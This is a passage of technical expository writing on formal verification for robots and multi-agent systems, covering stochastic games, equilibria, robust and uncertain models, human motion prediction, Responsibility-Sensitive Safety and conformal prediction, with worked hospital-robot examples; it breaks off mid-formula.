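Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, modelled the households as players in a turn-based game. For groups of every size, they calculated how much value (the number of jobs running divided by their cost) the members could guarantee themselves over three days if they were free to ignore the cost limit. A single household or a small group could guarantee its members more than any larger group could, so each household had a reason to ignore the limit. The earlier simulations couldn't have shown this, because every household in them obeyed the limit.

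The repaired protocol lets the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost is above the limit. This penalty makes full cooperation the best option, and small groups can no longer guarantee themselves more by cheating.

In the code on PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* page, the repair lets the manager cancel a job of its choice but doesn't require it to. The formula lets everyone outside a group, including the manager, act against that group. The result therefore shows that households that cheat risk having their jobs cancelled, but not that a real manager would cancel the right ones. If households noticed that the manager rarely cancelled anything, they might start cheating again.

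The model has 5,302 states with two households and 6.2 million with seven, and a single check of the seven-household model took about 12 minutes. Chen and colleagues couldn't analyse more than seven households, so the result for a whole street is an extrapolation.

Their second example uses games to study faults. A network of sensors has to agree on the best of three targets, and the planner controls only some of the sensors. The formula treats the rest as opponents, which covers any fault that the model's actions can represent. The network could lose control of a few sensors and still guarantee agreement in good time. However, the analysis assumes that the working sensors know which ones are faulty, so the real guarantee could be lower.

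### What an equilibrium promises

Most agents that share a building aren't opponents. Suppose the delivery robot and the cleaner arrive together at the lift, which has room for only one, and each has its own deadline. The table gives the probability that each meets its deadline, with the delivery robot's first.

| | cleaner waits | cleaner enters |
|---|---|---|
| delivery robot enters | 0.98, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 |
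| delivery robot waits | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.98 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by switching alone. "The delivery robot enters and the cleaner waits" is an equilibrium because the delivery robot would drop from 0.98 to 0.80 if it waited too, and the cleaner would drop from 0.90 to 0.50 if it entered. PRISM's formulas specify an equilibrium with the highest total across the players, called a social-welfare equilibrium. The total here is 1.88.

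The reverse arrangement, in which the cleaner enters and the delivery robot waits, is also an equilibrium with a total of 1.88. If each company's planner picks the equilibrium that favours its own robot, both robots enter and both probabilities fall to 0.50. In a third equilibrium, each robot enters at random 31% of the time, but each gets only 0.83. The delivery robot can guarantee itself 0.83 without any agreement by entering at random 17% of the time. If it instead always enters, relying on the cleaner to wait, its probability rises to 0.98 if the cleaner does wait but falls to 0.50 if the cleaner enters.

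The companies could let the lift toss a coin and tell the robots which goes first. Each robot then meets its deadline with probability 0.94 on average, and neither gains by disobeying. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a shared signal. Parker reports that such equilibria are 4 to 20 times faster to compute than Nash equilibria. The signal determines which equilibrium to play, but both robots still have to obey it.

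An equilibrium also depends on the model describing each player's aims correctly. If the cleaner's operator is paid for each lift journey, its robot may enter regardless of what the coin shows. The standard definition also considers only one player switching at a time. Two cleaners from the same company might both gain by switching together, which is why it was useful that the microgrid study checked groups of every size.

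People often don't play equilibria, even in simple games. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each move a third of the time, regardless of earlier moves. According to HackerNoon's *Understanding bias driven opponent models in competitive gameplay*, Wang and colleagues observed that players tend to repeat a move after winning and change it after losing. In a two-player game with opposed aims, such a mistake can't hurt an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because the equilibrium strategy is also the safe one. This protection doesn't carry over to the lift, where aims aren't directly opposed and a nurse who steps in at the wrong moment delays everybody.

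### Games with uncertain probabilities

So far we have assumed that the corridor game's four probabilities are exact. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces exact probabilities with intervals and adds nature, the imagined opponent in robust MDPs, as an extra player.

When two players have opposed aims, nature sides with the planner's opponent, so a single player can make both nature's choices and the opponent's. Each step of the game is split into two. First, the original players choose their actions, and the game moves to an intermediate state that records those choices. Then nature picks a distribution, and the next state is drawn from it. Nature only needs to choose among the finitely many extreme points of the set of allowed distributions, so the result is an ordinary two-player concurrent game.

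He and Parker prove that this game has the same value as the original game with intervals, and that it makes no difference whether nature chooses before or after the players. Their program therefore doesn't have to build the larger game. For each combination of actions, it finds the worst distribution by sorting and puts the resulting value in the table. It then solves the table as before.

Suppose the hospital knows only that the true value of the 0.9 entry in the corridor table is between 0.7 and 0.9. The program uses 0.7, so the two lines become 0.8 − 0.3q and 0.6 + 0.1q. They meet at q = 0.5, and the guarantee is 0.65. If the delivery robot kept its old strategy of going east a third of the time, it could guarantee only 0.63.

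He and Parker tested the method on standard benchmarks, mostly by allowing each uncertain probability to vary by 0.01 either way. When the agents had opposed aims, adding intervals at most roughly doubled the running time, and the program handled models with more than 2 million states. One large model ran faster with intervals because value iteration needed fewer rounds. Guaranteed performance can fall by more than one might expect from the size of the intervals. In a model of a radio user facing a jammer, the guaranteed probability of getting enough messages through fell from 0.77 to 0.71.

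Equilibria are much harder. Nature is now a third player that minimises the total for the other two. An equilibrium of this three-player game may not be an equilibrium under another model in the set, because the probabilities that minimise the total may not be the ones under which a player gains most by switching. The program therefore tests each candidate by calculating the most either player could gain by switching under any allowed model.

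For a robot-coordination model with 20,450 states, adding intervals raised the time to find an equilibrium from 9 seconds to 48 minutes. The time to answer a question about the same robots with opposed aims rose from 16 to 32 seconds. The largest equilibrium problem the program finished within two hours had about 413,000 states.

Sometimes no candidate can pass the test. Suppose the cleaner has to choose between two lifts, and each lift's success rate is somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9. The cleaner should always take the better lift, but either one could be better, so no strategy, random or not, is best in both cases. He and Parker use an example of this kind to show that an equilibrium valid under every model may not exist, even though each individual model has one.

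The cleaner can still guarantee 0.8 with either lift. But nobody can guarantee that it will never have a reason to change lifts, and the delivery robot's planner needs that guarantee if it relies on one lift staying free. A weaker guarantee is that the cleaner can never gain more than 0.05 by switching if it picks each lift half the time. Whether that gain is small enough to keep the cleaner to its plan depends on its operator.

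### Doing better than the worst case

If the cleaner in the corridor game always works in the east corridor, a robot that always goes west arrives on time with probability 0.8, but the safe strategy still gives only 0.7. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines this kind of gap as the most a player can forfeit by playing an equilibrium against a fixed, weaker opponent. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that equilibrium play is too conservative against opponents of limited rationality, but the best reply to an estimated opponent has no safety guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

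One compromise is to set a floor on worst-case performance. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, a 2026 paper on repeated games, allows only strategies within a fixed distance of one with a known worst-case value. This limit also applies to exploratory moves, so a wrong model of the opponent can reduce the gains but can't push performance below the floor. If the hospital accepts a floor of 0.65 instead of 0.70, the delivery robot can go east on one trip in six. It then arrives on time with probability 0.75 if the cleaner stays in the east and 0.65 if the cleaner switches to the west. The floor applies to each trip, so over 1,000 trips the hospital could lose 50 on-time deliveries compared with the safe strategy.

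Another method, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the learned model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that this amounts to choosing the best reply to the model under some limit on the loss. A small change in p can lower the guarantee. In the corridor game, with a model in which the cleaner is always in the east, the method switches from the safe strategy to "always go west" as p passes one half, and the guarantee falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

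In a repeated game, a player may be able to exploit an opponent without giving up any of the guarantee. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) developed algorithms for this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, after an earlier paper had conjectured that it was impossible. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that the algorithms depend on gifts, which are the opponent's mistakes that give the player more than the game's value even while it plays safely. The player can then risk these gains.

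The original corridor game has no gifts, because the safe strategy gives exactly 0.7 wherever the cleaner goes. Suppose instead that the cleaner sometimes works in the basement, which raises the probability of arriving on time to 0.95 in either corridor. Each such trip is a gift of 0.25. After one, the delivery robot could go west on the next two trips, each with a worst case of 0.6. Over the three trips it would expect at least 0.95 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.15 on-time deliveries, compared with 2.1 from three times the game's value.

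*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) reaches a similar goal by combining safe play with a learning algorithm. It proves that a player in a repeated game can exploit weak strategies with essentially no expected risk.

A player can also build a set of strategies that the opponent might be using, much like the uncertainty set in a robust MDP. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses a set that contains the opponent's actual strategy with high probability. Suppose the cleaner was in the east on 180 of 200 trips. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true rate at 0.804 or more, so always going west gives at least

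0.6 + 0.2 × 0.804 ≈ 0.76

This beats 0.70, but only if the cleaner keeps choosing independently and at the same rate. The automatic doors show how that condition can fail, and another agent can also break it deliberately. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) describes what Sandholm called the get-taught-and-exploited problem, in which an opponent behaves predictably for a few rounds to mislead a learner and then exploits the learner. A floor limits the damage from this, but a set based on past behaviour doesn't.

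The guaranteed minimum payoff may be uncertain. Jeary and Turrini point out that researchers have applied safe exploitation to small games with known equilibria, whereas programs for large games such as no-limit Texas hold 'em poker compute equilibria of simplified versions. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the usual standard is too strict because the starting strategy in such games is already exploitable. It requires only that adapting to the opponent doesn't make the strategy more exploitable.

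Most of these results concern two players with opposed aims. For other games, Damer and Gini propose a method with two settings, one for confidence in the prediction and one for the acceptable worst-case loss. *Safe Equilibrium* extends the restricted response to several opponents by giving each a separate level of trust.

All these methods let a gain in one round make up for a loss in another. That is reasonable for late deliveries but not for collisions, because early arrivals don't make up for an injured nurse. The hospital could let the robot exploit the cleaner's habits to save time, but it should require every strategy the robot considers to meet the collision limit in the worst case.

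## Modelling what people will do

Planners need a milder assumption about people than the worst case. They can assign a probability to each thing a person might do, or they can assume that people act within reasonable limits and guarantee safety within those limits. If a planner had to allow for anything a nurse in the corridor might do, the only safe plan would be to keep its robot parked, because a person who wants to walk into a slow robot usually can. The planner also can't predict her actions by solving a game for an equilibrium, as it can with a cleaning robot, because nobody has written down her objective.

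### Noisily rational people

A common probability model assumes that people mostly do what serves their purpose, with some randomness. Each action a has a score Q(a), which measures how well it serves the person's goal, and the probability of the action is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

where the sum covers all the actions open to the person. The number β sets how strongly people favour the better actions. At β = 0 they choose completely at random, and at a very large β they almost always pick the best action.

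Suppose a nurse is walking to a door 10 metres away, and Q is minus the total distance she will have walked when she gets there. If her next one-metre step goes straight ahead, the total is 10 metres. If she steps off at 45 degrees and then heads for the door, it is 10.32 metres. With only these two actions, the probability of going straight is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.32β)):

| β | straight ahead | diagonal |
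|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.504 | 0.496 |
| 10 | 0.961 | 0.039 |

Engineers can write Q themselves, as here, or infer it from recorded behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. Either way, Q may be wrong. If the nurse is going to a colleague, a planner with β = 10 will keep predicting that she is about to turn towards the door.

### Predictions that widen

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to notice such errors while the robot is moving. It treats β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's actions, and estimates it from those actions. A nurse who ignores the door may be rational, but a low β still represents the planner's uncertainty about where she is going.

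The planner keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step. Suppose it considers only 0.05 and 10, and the nurse's straight walk so far has raised the probability of β = 10 to 0.9. She then takes a diagonal step. The probability of β = 10 falls to

0.9 × 0.039 / (0.9 × 0.039 + 0.1 × 0.496) ≈ 0.41

and a second diagonal step brings it down to about 0.05. The predicted probability that her next step goes straight ahead drops from 0.92 to 0.69 and then to 0.53. Confidence returns more slowly, since it takes about four straight steps to make up for one diagonal one. The planner also lets its estimates drift back towards equal probabilities between steps, so that old observations gradually lose their influence.

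The planner uses these estimates to calculate where the person might be at each future moment. At each step, it applies the formula to every position she could have reached and calculates the probabilities of her next positions. The prediction is a narrow band leading to the goal when β is probably high, and spreads out in all directions when β is probably low.

The robot's own position is uncertain too. Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, which cannot follow a planned path exactly because of its inertia and the wind. An existing method called FaSTrack accounts for the worst case by calculating in advance a box around the planned position that the quadcopter never leaves, provided the wind stays within an assumed limit. The planner enlarges the danger zone around each planned position by the size of this box and adds up the probability that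 the person will be inside the enlarged zone. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner rejects that position and looks for another path.

For the main tests, the team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared their adaptive planner with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one with β fixed at 10. When people walked straight to a goal that was in the planner's model, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the planner's map, the adaptive planner stayed farther from them and reached its own goal sooner than either fixed planner. When people walked to a goal that wasn't in the planner's model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive planner was several seconds faster. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person.

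### What "probabilistically safe" meant

The 1% limit applies to each moment of the flight separately. Fisac and colleagues estimate the collision probability of a whole path by its riskiest moment, and they acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic. The planner would accept a path with ten moments of 0.9% risk each, although the total risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%. They defend the estimate by arguing that the quadcopter keeps re-planning and can change course as the risk rises. That is plausible for a slow drone with room to move, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk over the whole flight stays below 1%.

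The 1% is also a probability under the model. Even 48 flights without a collision would show only that the real rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. A low β makes the predicted person move randomly, but random movement isn't the most dangerous case. Somebody who takes 16 one-metre steps in random directions typically ends up about 4 metres from where she started, while a nurse who takes the same steps straight towards a door that isn't in the model ends up 16 metres away. A wide prediction can therefore give very little probability to the place where she is going.

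Finally, the method assumes that people don't react to the robot. This had to be true in the tests, which used replayed walks, but it is rarely true in a corridor.

### Faster versions for more people

The journal article *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues) developed the idea further, and others extended it to several robots and to people who change their goals. According to *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), the demonstrations still involved at most two people and slow robots, because the calculation had to cover every position a person might occupy.

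Lu and colleagues replace that calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers. Each one draws a goal and a value of β from the current estimates and walks according to the formula. A graphics processor moves all of them at once, so a prediction for one person takes about 8 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a simple version on an ordinary processor. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, their robot moved among up to five people at an average of 0.7 metres per second. With a different planner and two people, it reached 1.1 metres per second.

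The faster version gives a weaker guarantee. It penalises a position only if the collision probability is at least 10%, ten times the limit that Fisac and colleagues used, and it leaves out the tracking-error box. If the first planner found no collision-free path in time, the robot continued on its previous one. Lu and colleagues report near misses, which they attribute to inaccurate tracking and to differences between the model and real people. They also noticed that people often adjusted their movements to the robot.

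With several people in the room, the predictions covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. To fix this, the team assumed that a person who is standing still won't suddenly move off at high speed. This freed up space but added a domain assumption, which a nurse whose pager goes off would break.

### Models learned from recorded behaviour

If engineers have recordings of how people behave, they can include a model of a person in an MDP and check formulas against it. Researchers often call this model an operator model when the person operates the machine, but the method also works for passers-by. In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues used data from people who walked along a pavement in a virtual environment while avoiding obstacles and collecting litter.

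The data give each movement (left, straight or right) a score for each task, based on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. A weighted sum of these scores goes into the same exponential formula as before, with 1/β now called the "temperature". Sometimes the data don't determine the scores, for example when two obstacles are equally near and the person could be avoiding either. Junges and colleagues leave such cases open as a choice in the model and calculate the lowest and highest probabilities over all the ways to settle them. When they add a robot, an opponent makes the open choices, which turns the model into a stochastic game. The robot's guarantee then holds for every way of filling the gaps in the data.

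The result can show how much safety a robot gives up to cross faster. On a small grid where a fixed rule settled the open choices, one strategy had a 0.92 probability of crossing without a crash within 10 steps and a 0.93 probability within 30 steps. For another strategy, the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.99.

The check also exposed faults in the model of the person. The simulated people walked in wavy lines because the scores rewarded them for reaching markers along the pavement but didn't penalise detours. They also often walked off the edge of the grid, which the scores didn't take into account. The 0.99 guarantee therefore applies to people who walk like this. The team could find such faults by checking the human model alone, before adding a robot, and this may be the method's most practical use at present. The full game is slow to solve: an 8-by-8 grid took up to 80 minutes with the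 faster way of building the model, and an 11-by-11 grid took 70 hours. A robot would therefore need its strategy prepared in advance.

A learned model may also wrongly assume that people see what the robot sees. In *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems*, Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu study cars that each assume the others have the same picture of the road. In one example, a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian moves with probability p at each step, and the best decision changes from "go" to "stop" as p passes 0.5. If the driver in front estimates 0.6 and the driver behind estimates 0.4, the front driver brakes while the rear driver expects both to continue. Carr and colleagues connect this to reports of human drivers hitting automated cars from behind, since a driver who sees an empty road has no reason to expect sudden braking.

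### Rare behaviour on German highways

All these models describe ordinary behaviour reasonably well, but a safety guarantee depends on rare behaviour. Cheng and colleagues, who argued for the risk limit of 10⁻⁸ or less discussed earlier, tested how well the usual models predict rare behaviour. They used highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones filmed above German highways.

The researchers made the test as easy as they could. They gave the models the first two seconds of each 10-second path and had them predict the rest. For every test path, the training data contained paths that began within two feet of it and had similar traffic around them, so no test situation was unfamiliar. The researchers also supplied the lane each driver was heading for. They counted a prediction as wrong only if the car left the predicted region within two seconds, because they assumed a real planner would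 have made a new prediction by then.

For each type of model, the table gives the lowest risk limit that Cheng and colleagues found in earlier work and how the model did in their tests.

| Type of model | Lowest limit in earlier work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian: errors follow a bell curve | 0.001 | Roughly right down to 0.01, very inaccurate below |
| Noisily rational | 0.01 | Same as the Gaussian for this task |
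| Quantile regression: learns a region that holds a chosen share of paths | 0.05 | Good above 0.1, quickly worse below |
| Scenario optimisation: draws a region around all the recorded paths | 0.01 | Errs on the safe side, but 40,000 similar paths support a limit of only about 0.0001 |
| Hidden Markov model: infers a driver's intention | 0.01 | In artificial data, often too uncertain to tell two intentions apart at 10⁻⁸ |

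At low limits, the models often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. Combining two, three or four bell curves, for example one for each manoeuvre, didn't help. The noisily rational model does no better because its score here is the car's distance from its expected position, which the exponential formula also turns into a bell curve.

A bell curve can fit most of the data and still badly underestimate how often large errors occur. Suppose that drivers' errors follow a bell curve, except that one driver in 10,000 is distracted and has errors three times as large. With a limit of 0.01 on the violation rate, the distracted drivers raise the true rate by only 0.4%, too little to notice. With a limit of 10⁻⁸, the true rate is about 560 times the limit, and nearly all the violations come from distracted drivers.

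More data cannot fix the bell curve, because its shape is wrong. Quantile regression assumes no shape, but it needs enough examples of rare paths to place the boundary accurately. Cheng and colleagues found that a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as much data. If this trend continues down to a limit of 10⁻⁸, the method would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The estimate is rough because the trend comes from much higher limits, but a theoretical lower bound on the data needed grows at least as fast as the trend.

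Generative models, which produce random example paths, need a lot of data and many samples. Cheng and colleagues estimated that 10⁸ samples would take one such model more than a month. Computing speed is becoming less of an obstacle, since 10⁸ samples would take about a minute and a half at the rate Lu and colleagues report for their simulated walkers. But more samples only give a more precise estimate of the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

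Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by adding independent backups, but Cheng and colleagues point out that they can't assume predictors of human behaviour fail independently. When a driver does something nobody has recorded before, three predictors trained on similar data will probably all miss it.

A driver who leaves the predicted region doesn't necessarily cause a collision. If only one departure in 100 caused a collision, a limit of 10⁻⁶ on departures would be enough. But somebody would have to justify the one-in-100 figure, and the models in the table are far too inaccurate to meet even the 10⁻⁶ limit.

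### Newer predictors

Motion predictors have become much more accurate since 2021, but not at these limits. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the same highway recordings and corrects its regions with 685 examples held out of training. Even a region wide enough to cover all 685 could support a miss rate no lower than about 1 in 686. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests regions for city traffic at a miss rate of 0.1. Even at that rate, the region's radius grows from about 1 metre after half a second to about 27 metres after six seconds, which is wide enough to cover several lanes.

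Recent work addresses the bell curve's faults at moderate limits. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) finds that the usual training method tends to produce predictors that are overconfident or underconfident. A new training method made their stated confidence more accurate, and robots using them completed more tasks, although their trips became somewhat longer. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) resets the size of its regions using separate data, because the bell-curve formula is exact only if the errors follow a bell curve. However, the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that current predictors often underestimate their uncertainty in new or interactive situations, which Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out of their test.

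### Rules of reasonable conduct

Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing some of the probabilities with rules that people can be relied on to follow. For example, a driver who has slowed down to let somebody merge won't speed up and hit them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye had earlier introduced the best-known system of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They too argued that test driving cannot prove safety, because a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one fatality per 10⁹ hours, and start again after every change to the software.

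RSS is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It turns five rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum distance to the car in front is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

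or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8, all in metres per second squared. Then

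d = 15 + 0.25 + 31² / 10 − 30² / 16 = 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, and the formula guarantees that it can then stop in time. Once the gap is safe again, or the rear car has stopped, the same argument applies again. The car can treat each neighbour separately and follow the strictest limit, so the calculation stays fast in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to confirm that cars do not collide along the direction of travel.

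The formula uses domain assumptions rather than probabilities of human behaviour. The most important is that the front car brakes no harder than B. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car still hits it at about 38 km/h. Engineers could choose a higher B, but allowing for a car that stops instantly would increase the gap to 111 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the compromise as assuming that the car ahead will brake like a normal car, not a race car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

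Physical conditions can make the assumptions false even if every driver behaves well. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the formula needs correct measurements and that ice and slopes change the safe distance. If the rear car in the example reaches a patch of ice where it can brake at only 2 m/s², the distance it needs rises from 55 to 199 metres, and by then it is too late to drop back.

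IEEE 2846, a standard from the international engineering association IEEE (2022), lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. It doesn't prescribe RSS or any other formula. A recommended practice from IEEE (2024) explains how to choose and check values for these assumptions. According to IEEE's working group, the standard doesn't cover errors in prediction or perception, and it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

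### When people break the rules

One objection to all such rules is that people break them. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how well drivers kept a safe distance in 14.3 million data points from Waymo's recordings. Just over half followed the rule strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly.

This affects the guarantee less than it might seem to. The proof for the car in front requires only that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B, so it holds even if other drivers don't keep a safe distance. Drivers who follow too closely can still hit the automated car from behind, and RSS doesn't rule this out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot prevent all of them from hitting it. Their goal is a car that never causes an accident and that makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes.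 *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) similarly argues that it is unrealistic to expect everyone to follow the rules all the time, but that the rules still determine who was responsible for an accident.

That reply addresses blame, but passengers also want to know how likely they are to be hurt. Engineers therefore need to know how often people break the assumptions, and measuring rare violations again takes a great deal of data. The problem is smaller, though, because they need to estimate only how often drivers brake harder than B, instead of the probability of every path a driver might take. The car can also check this assumption as it drives.

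The hospital could use the same approach in its corridors. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, responds within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.7 seconds and 0.45 metres to stop. If people walk at up to 2 metres per second, a nurse could cover 1.4 metres while it stops, so the robot must start braking when anybody comes within 1.85 metres. It could then hardly pass anyone in an ordinary corridor. At 0.3 metres per second, the distance shrinks to 0.78 metres and the robot can get by. This guarantees that the robot will have stopped before anybody reaches it, though a distracted nurse could still walk into it.

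A nurse running to an emergency at 4 metres per second would exceed the assumed speed. This is foreseeable, since hospital staff do run to emergencies. If the hospital raises the assumed speed to 4 metres per second, even the slow robot needs 1.48 metres.

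## Prediction regions from data, and people who react to the plan

If the planner assumes that anybody might run at 4 metres per second, the robot has to stop even for strolling nurses. The robot can often pass closer if it measures how far people have strayed from its past predictions. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns these measurements into a prediction region that contains a person's path with a stated probability. It needs no model of why people move as they do and doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

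### From past errors to a radius

Planners mostly use split conformal prediction, which measures a predictor's errors on data not used to train it. Suppose the hospital robot predicts where a nurse will be at each moment of the next five seconds. Engineers record 19 new encounters as calibration data and score each one by the largest distance between the nurse's predicted and actual positions at any moment. The largest of the 19 scores is 0.9 metres.

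With N scores and a risk limit of ε, the radius of the prediction region is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 19 and ε = 0.05, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the radius is the largest score, 0.9 metres.

If the next encounter and the 19 recorded ones all come from the same source, each of the 20 has the same chance of having the largest score. The next encounter therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all the others, so the nurse stays within 0.9 metres of her predicted path with probability at least 0.95.

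The region is a tube around the predicted path. If the robot must stay 0.5 metres from the nurse, the planner keeps it 1.4 metres from each predicted position. The score is the largest error over the five seconds, so the 5% limit covers the entire encounter. Fisac and colleagues instead applied their limit to each moment. A poor predictor makes the tube wider but doesn't make the guarantee false. If the tube fills the corridor, the planner finds no path and the robot has to wait.

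With only 18 recordings, k would still be 19, but there would be no 19th score, so the radius would be infinite. A finite radius requires at least 1/ε − 1 recordings. Cheng and colleagues recommended a limit of ε = 10⁻⁸ for safety-critical robots, which would require at least 99,999,999 recordings.

The table also gives the number of runs needed for a two-layer guarantee.

| Risk limit ε | Runs for an averaged guarantee | Runs for a two-layer guarantee with δ = 0.05 |
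|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99,999,999 | about 300 million |

These are the smallest numbers that give any radius. The radius is then the largest recorded error, so a single odd encounter can make it very wide.

### What the promise covers

The basic guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the next encounter. If many hospitals each recorded 19 encounters, about 38% would get a radius that misses more than 5% of the time, and about 14% would get one that misses more than 10% of the time.

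A robot that uses the same recordings for every trip needs the two-layer form. One simple way to get it is to replace ε in the calculation by

ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For N = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.061, so the radius becomes the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st. The correction is crude at low limits. At ε = 0.001 it needs about 1.5 million runs to give any radius, while the exact calculation behind the table needs 2,995.

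Both forms rest on a domain assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded encounters and the next one is equally likely. Independent encounters from an unchanging source meet this condition. A thousand clips of the same four nurses on one afternoon don't meet it if the robot is about to encounter a fifth nurse, and neither do recordings from the day shift if the robot also works at night.

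Even when the condition holds, the misses may all involve one group of people. If one encounter in 20 involves a running nurse, a tube that misses every running nurse and nobody else still meets the 5% limit.

### When the plan changes the people

Suppose the engineers recorded their encounters while the robot drove slowly along the wall, and most nurses walked straight on. With a radius of 0.9 metres, the planner finds that the robot can drive faster and nearer the middle. Nurses now stop or step aside, so the old predictor makes larger errors. The recordings no longer describe the people the robot meets, so they no longer support the 0.95. The engineers can record new encounters, but those produce a new radius and then a new plan, which the nurses also react to.

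Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025). Their follow-up, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), shows that the same loop can arise without any people. In its example, a machine has to keep its position x at 0 or above. The controller's model assumes that the machine moves at velocity u, the control input, but the real velocity is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign.

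The calibration runs used a fixed negative u, which moved the machine away from the boundary, so every run was safe. Conformal prediction then gave a margin r for the model's error. To stay safe by that margin, the new controller must choose a u of at least r at the boundary, which drives the machine across it. The model's error there is 2u, at least twice the margin. A larger margin would only make the controller push harder in the wrong direction.

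Some tasks largely avoid the problem because the other party hardly reacts. Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, calibrated a cruise controller on samples of how the car ahead accelerates and brakes. Their method allowed 5.9 m/s² more acceleration on average than planning for the worst case. The guarantee required 85% of trials to meet the safety criterion, and 99.97% of 10,000 simulated trials did. However, the proof assumes that the lead car's acceleration at each time step is independent of the previous step. A real driver who starts braking hard usually keeps braking, so the calculated risk over several steps could be too low.

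### Enlarging the radius before each change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the loop by changing the plan gradually and allowing for people's reaction before each change. Their method works in rounds. In the first round, the planner uses a radius so large that the plan is known to be safe. The robot carries out this plan many times, and the engineers calculate the radius q that conformal prediction gives for the new recordings, using the two-layer correction. This q is valid for the current plan. For the next plan, the method adds an allowance:

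next radius ≥ q + β × (largest change in the controls at any moment)

Here β is an upper bound on how far any person's path can move per unit of change in the robot's controls. If every path moves by at most 0.2 metres, every score rises by at most 0.2 metres, so adding 0.2 metres to the radius restores the guarantee.

To calculate β, the engineers need limits on how strongly one movement affects the next:

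β = (c × A + d) × (1 + g + g² + … + gᵀ⁻¹)

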